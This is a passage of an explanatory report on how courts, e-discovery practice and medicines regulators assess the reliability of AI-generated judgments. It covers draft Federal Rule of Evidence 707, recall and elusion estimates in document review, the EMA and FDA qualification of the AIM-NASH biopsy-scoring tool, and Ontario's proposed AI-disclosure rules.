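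The party would usually need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, and the committee's example is convincing validation tests and objective studies that indicate a low error rate. If the party can't show that the system produced the evidence reliably, the court excludes it.

The committee expects courts to consider these questions, among others:

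- Are the inputs adequate, and do the training data represent the population in the case?
- Has anyone validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case?
- What records does the system keep, and can someone reproduce or audit the output?
- Have evaluators independent of the developer tested the system, and can the opponent get access to it?
- Has the opponent received enough information about how and why the system works?

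The auditor could answer some of these questions well. The labelled transcripts come from the same collection as the flags, so the judge was validated in the circumstances in which it was used, and the auditor is independent of the judge's developer. But the auditor might be unable to reproduce the verdicts if the judge is a hosted model and its provider has withdrawn the old version.

The last question is the hardest to answer for any language model. Under the committee's draft guidance, if nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, courts should usually find that the party hasn't shown its method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by showing that its error rate is low, for example through validation studies. Calibration could supply the error rate, but an auditor who uses another company's model probably can't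 explain its training in any detail.

The draft also doesn't define a low error rate, and the auditor's judge has several error rates. It misjudges 7% of all transcripts, flags 5% of the harmless ones, and misses 21% of the violations, and 30% of its flags are false alarms. A company using a flag against one customer might quote the 7%, but the 30% is the relevant rate for that customer. A court should ask for the error rate among verdicts like the one in front of it.

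The party has to show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that the requirements are met. That standard applies to the reliability of the method, so a flag with a 70% chance of being right doesn't satisfy the rule just because 70% is more than half.

The draft guidance allows AI evidence to be discounted even after a court admits it. The opposing party could offer reports, data or an expert to undermine the output, or show that the system has given inconsistent answers. The committee also suggests that courts consider warning jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they shouldn't assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

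### Why Rule 707 is not in force

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first version, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

Commenters disagreed about whether courts need the rule yet. Some wanted to wait because they saw no current problem. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some commenters wanted to require an expert every time, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. The revised draft is a compromise between these positions.

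Cost is a serious objection to requiring experts. National Law Review describes the concern that only well-funded parties could afford specialists in complex AI systems. A defendant who benefits from the rule when it excludes unreliable results might be unable to pay for the expert needed to introduce a reliable one. Published validation studies would reduce that cost if several parties could rely on them, but each party would still have to show that the study's conditions resembled those in its case.

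The scope of the rule has been harder to settle. The first version covered "machine-generated" evidence, with an exception for simple scientific instruments such as thermometers. The American Association for Justice objected that this version could still make routine evidence, such as location data and surveillance footage, harder to admit. The revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead. Read literally, its definition (a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans) could include a spam filter.

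In May 2026 the committee held off sending the revised draft out for comment so that panels of technology experts and lawyers could examine it first. The panels met in Boston on 15 October. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the panelists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", so they couldn't say clearly when the rule would apply.

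Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the proposed rule was more than three years from taking effect. On 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. In late 2026, a federal court can therefore apply Rule 702 when an expert relies on an AI judge's verdicts, but it has no equivalent rule for a witness who simply reports them.

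### Recall and elusion in document review

Courts also deal with machine judgments before a trial starts. In US civil cases, each side has to search its own files and hand over relevant documents. When there are too many files for lawyers to read, software can sort them into those worth reading and those to set aside.

The opposing party usually can't see which documents the software discarded, so the party that ran the search needs to estimate how many relevant documents it missed. Lawyers use two measures. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Elusion is the share of the discarded documents that are relevant.

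Suppose a company has 100,000 emails. The software selects 10,000, and lawyers read all of these and find 900 relevant ones. They then read a random sample of 1,500 from the 90,000 discarded emails and find 15 that are relevant. Elusion is 15 / 1,500 = 1%, so the discarded emails contain about 900 relevant ones:

recall = 900 / (900 + 900) = 50%.

The search missed half of the relevant emails, even though its elusion was only 1%. If the lawyers had found 9,000 relevant emails among the selected 10,000, the same elusion would have given a recall of 91%. Lawyers can't distinguish these two searches by elusion alone, because it depends on how rare relevant documents are. The same problem arises in the auditor's sample, where only 3.3% of the unflagged transcripts contained a violation, yet the judge missed about one violation in five.

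| Relevant emails found | Elusion | Estimated relevant emails missed | Recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1% | 900 | 50% | 38–62% |
| 9,000 | 1% | 900 | 91% | 86–94% |

Finding 15 relevant emails out of 1,500 puts elusion between about 0.6% and 1.6%, and the intervals come from that uncertainty. They don't account for any mistakes the lawyers may have made in classifying the emails.

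Mistakes by the lawyers who check a sample of the discarded emails matter a great deal when relevant documents are rare. If the lawyers wrongly marked 1% of the irrelevant emails in the sample as relevant, measured elusion (the share of discarded emails that are relevant) would double to about 2%, and estimated recall would fall from 50% to 33%. If they instead overlooked half of the relevant ones, recall would appear to be 67%. Only the second mistake benefits the party that ran the search. A useful safeguard would be to mix in emails the software kept and have the sample read by someone who doesn't know which ones it discarded.

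The lawyers could also estimate recall from 1,500 emails drawn at random from the whole collection. In the first case, that sample would contain only about 27 relevant emails. If the search had found half of them, the interval for recall would run from roughly 32% to 68%. Sampling the discarded emails is more precise here because the lawyers have already read everything the software selected.

No federal rule sets a minimum recall. The parties can agree on a target, or a judge can decide whether the search was adequate and order more searching if it wasn't. Someone can therefore go back and look for a missed document, but a false flag about a customer may have no such practical remedy.

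### Reading liver biopsies with AIM-NASH

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have both approved an AI tool, AIM-NASH, for scoring liver biopsies in trials of treatments for MASH, a disease in which fat in the liver causes inflammation and scarring. AIM-NASH is an image-analysis system, not a language model, but like an AI judge, it takes over part of a human grader's work.

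AIM-NASH scores fat and inflammation from 0 to 3 each, ballooning (swollen liver cells) from 0 to 2, and fibrosis (scarring) from 0 to 4. Trials use these scores to decide which patients can enter and whether a drug has worked, so errors could change a trial's result.

PathAI, the Boston company that developed the tool, had to provide the evidence. According to Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease trials* (2025), PathAI trained the tool on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, covering over 5,000 biopsies from nine trials. The company tested it on an internal set of biopsies and then on a held-out set, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance for both. After the tool met the criteria, PathAI locked it and began the main validation.

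Biopsies don't come with known correct scores, so pathologists supplied the reference scores for validating AIM-NASH, an AI tool that scores liver biopsies. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), two pathologists read each slide in almost all of the studies, and a third settled their disagreements. PathAI then compared the panel's scores with those from AIM-NASH and those from individual pathologists working without it. The individual pathologists' scores provide a human baseline, which many validations of AI judges lack.

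The measure was linearly weighted kappa, which counts a two-step disagreement twice as much as a one-step disagreement. To pass as "non-inferior", the tool needed a kappa no further below the pathologists' than a margin set in advance. Suppose the pathologists' kappa with the panel was 0.60, the tool's was 0.58, and the margin was 0.10. The tool would pass if the confidence interval for the difference of −0.02 stayed above −0.10.

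| Study | Fat | Inflammation | Ballooning | Fibrosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM-NASH alone | Non-inferior | Non-inferior | Superior | Non-inferior |
| Pathologist using AIM-NASH | Non-inferior | Superior | Superior | Non-inferior |

The second row matters most for the regulators' decisions because it tests the tool as trials will use it. But the comparison still measures agreement with pathologists, so if the panel and the pathologists who supplied the training labels share a mistaken habit, AIM-NASH could have learned it without lowering its kappa.

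### Testing the same biopsy at different sites

AIM-NASH produced identical scores when run five times. This consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, as earlier tests showed. Because the image can also change in a real trial, PathAI had three outside sites scan slides from the same 150 cases, with different operators but the same model of scanner. The goal was for the tool's scores to agree across sites at least 85% of the time.

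| Feature | AIM-NASH agreement across sites | 95% interval | Average agreement between two pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 85.6% | 80.8–90.0% | 70.3% |
| Inflammation | 84.7% | 80.0–89.1% | 45.3% |
| Ballooning | 91.2% | 87.2–94.9% | 55.6% |
| Fibrosis | 86.8% | 82.3–91.1% | 61.5% |

Only ballooning was clearly above the 85% goal. The other three were close, but their intervals extended below it. The European Medicines Agency accepted PathAI's argument that the results were still better than published figures for people, and that differences in how laboratories prepare slides may have lowered the results.

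The last column makes the tool look better than a fair comparison would, because it compares one system's agreement with itself to the agreement between different people. A closer comparison is with a pathologist who reads the same biopsy twice, for which PathAI cited published figures of 0.55 to 0.72. AIM-NASH agreed with itself 93% to 96% of the time when the same site rescanned a slide, so the tool is more consistent than people on this comparison too.

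Agreement was lower for the mildest fibrosis, at around 70% for stages 0 and 1, although these figures rest on only 9 and 12 samples. The tool was more consistent at separating stages 0 and 1 from the more severe stages, with 95.7% agreement across scanners. Only about a third of its fibrosis disagreements were between these two groups. Its inconsistency would therefore affect a trial that uses this division to select patients less than one that counts every change of stage.

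Slide quality also mattered. The tool's fibrosis scores agreed less well on slides from REGENERATE, one of the trials that supplied biopsies, which had faded stains and were in some cases several years old. During a trial, a pathologist could ask for a new stain or scan, but that wasn't possible in this study.

### When the pathologists disagree about what they see

AIM-NASH also colours the areas of a slide where it has detected each feature, to guide the pathologist. PathAI tested these overlays on 160 small image frames per feature. Three liver pathologists judged whether each overlay had captured enough of the feature. PathAI required the lower bound of the success rate's confidence interval to exceed 85%.

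Ballooning missed that requirement because the lower end of the interval around its 87% success rate was 83%. The pathologists' individual rates, averaged in that figure, differed widely. Two pathologists considered the overlay adequate in 96% and 94% of the frames where they saw ballooning, but the third did so in only 72%.

The three pathologists didn't agree on which cells were ballooned. They saw ballooning in 44%, 58% and 69% of the frames, and all three saw it in only 55% of the frames where at least one did. When PathAI counted only the 65 frames where all three had seen ballooning, the third pathologist's success rate rose to 85%. This suggests that much of the low score came from disputed frames. But undisputed frames may be easier, so they can't show how well the overlay works on difficult tissue.

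Frame selection adds another uncertainty. PathAI used AIM-NASH's own output as a rough guide to find frames that might contain each feature, and a pathologist who couldn't see the overlays then chose from them. To limit the bias, PathAI included about twice as many frames as it needed in the first selection, but tissue that the tool tends to overlook could still have been underrepresented.

This study tested a visual aid, not the scores themselves. It is still useful evidence about the scores because it shows how little agreement on ballooning there is for any tool to match. The superior result for ballooning in the main studies means that AIM-NASH came closer to a panel's consensus than individual pathologists did.

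### What the regulators approved

The EMA's medicines committee adopted its opinion on AIM-NASH in February 2025, its first on an AI-based method. In December 2025 the FDA qualified AIM-NASH as its first AI drug development tool. The FDA describes the results more cautiously than the EMA does, saying that AI-assisted readings were "similar" to those of individual pathologists when both were compared with expert consensus (FDA, 2025).

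Both regulators approved AIM-NASH only as an aid. A pathologist has to review the slide and accept or reject each of the four scores. The EMA's opinion also has the pathologist check whether the sample is usable and look for anything else of note. The FDA makes pathologists fully responsible for the final interpretation. MASH trials currently have several experts read each biopsy independently, whereas the EMA's opinion allows a single central pathologist to work with the tool, which saves experts' time but still requires one of them.

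A pathologist who sees the tool's score may judge less independently than one who doesn't, just as crowd workers' labels moved towards a model's suggestions in the study described earlier. PathAI's final study tested the pathologist and the tool together, so its results include any such influence. Those results might not apply to a busier pathologist who accepted nearly every score without looking closely.

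The European Medicines Agency's approval of AIM-NASH covers only the locked version of the tool, used in phase 2 and 3 MASH trials on slides scanned with the Aperio AT2. The agency encourages PathAI to improve the tool, but a major change, such as a substantial amount of new training data, might require a new qualification. A drug company that uses a version with minor changes has to document and justify them when it applies to sell its drug.

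The EMA has no procedure yet for amending a qualification, so applicants may have to address the changes separately in each application. It warns that several major changes could make this impractical. A hosted language model would be poorly suited to these conditions unless its provider guaranteed a fixed version for the whole trial, which can last years.

### Developers and outside auditors

PathAI designed the AIM-NASH studies and supplied the data, but regulators reviewed them and decided whether the tool was good enough for drug trials. PathAI also contracted the pathologists whose consensus scores were used to check the mix of slides in the overlay study. Paying raters is normal and doesn't make their labels wrong, but an outside reviewer should know who chose them, how they worked and whether they could see the tool's output.

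Developers of AI benchmarks can publish scores without such a review. OpenAI didn't need a regulator's approval to use GPT-4.1 as the grader for the medical benchmark HealthBench, but it did compare the model with physicians, which is more evidence than many benchmarks provide. GPT-4.1 scored above the average physician grader in five of seven themes. It is now an old model, and anyone who replaces it with a newer grader needs a new comparison. The software gates described in the previous section can force a team to make that comparison, but the same team can lower the threshold for passing.

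An outside auditor can add the independence that a developer's own tests lack. The auditor needs the AI judge's verdicts, prompt and version, and enough of the original transcripts to draw a random sample. A summary of the developer's agreement figures wouldn't be enough, because the auditor couldn't use it to check the reference labels or find violations the judge missed. ISO/IEC 17025 sets comparable requirements for laboratories.

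### Exclusion, discounting and disclosure

Another possible approach is to make parties disclose how they used AI, while judges keep their discretion to assess reliability. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has proposed this for civil cases. Parties would have to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), whose author sits on the subcommittee that drafted the proposal. In November 2026 the proposal was with the province's Attorney General for approval.

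| Body | What someone must show | Who checks | What happens if it is missing | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts, expert uses AI | The expert's methods, including the AI tool, are reliable | The court, with challenges from the opponent | The court excludes the testimony | In force |
| US federal courts, AI output without an expert | The draft Rule 707 would require the same reliability | The court, after notice to the opponent | The court would exclude the output | Draft only |
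| US civil discovery | The search for documents was adequate | The opponent, then the court if they disagree | The court can order further searches | In use, with no fixed minimum recall |
| EMA | The tool performs acceptably against an expert panel, in a defined use | The EMA's medicines committee, then a pathologist for each score | The tool doesn't qualify, and the pathologist can reject individual scores | AIM-NASH qualified in its locked version |
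| FDA | Assisted readings compare acceptably with expert consensus | The FDA, then a pathologist for each score | The same | AIM-NASH qualified |
| Ontario civil courts | The AI system, training methods and prompts | The opponent and the court | The court would assess reliability at its discretion | Awaiting approval |

Excluding an AI judge's output protects a jury from a number that nobody can evaluate, but it can also keep out useful evidence from a party that can't afford an expert. Admitting the output and letting jurors discount it avoids this problem, provided that they know how much to discount it. Jurors who are warned only that machines make mistakes don't know whether 3% or 30% of the flags are wrong, so they might ignore a well-calibrated AI judge or trust a bad one.

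Disclosure takes the least work and is effective when the opponent has the means to act on it. Someone who receives a prompt and a model's name still has to collect labels to find out how often the AI judge is wrong. Ontario's committee considered its proposals a supplement to existing law, while the Toronto Lawyers' Association argued that courts could already apply the current rules to AI-generated evidence. If the association is right, the main benefit of the proposals would be that opponents learn about the AI early enough to test it.

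The medicines regulators ask for the most evidence, but their question is also the easiest to answer. They evaluated one tool that performs one task on one kind of image, and drug companies can wait for the result. A court may see a different model and task in every case. It can't validate each system in advance, so it depends on the parties to provide error rates measured under conditions close enough to those in the dispute.
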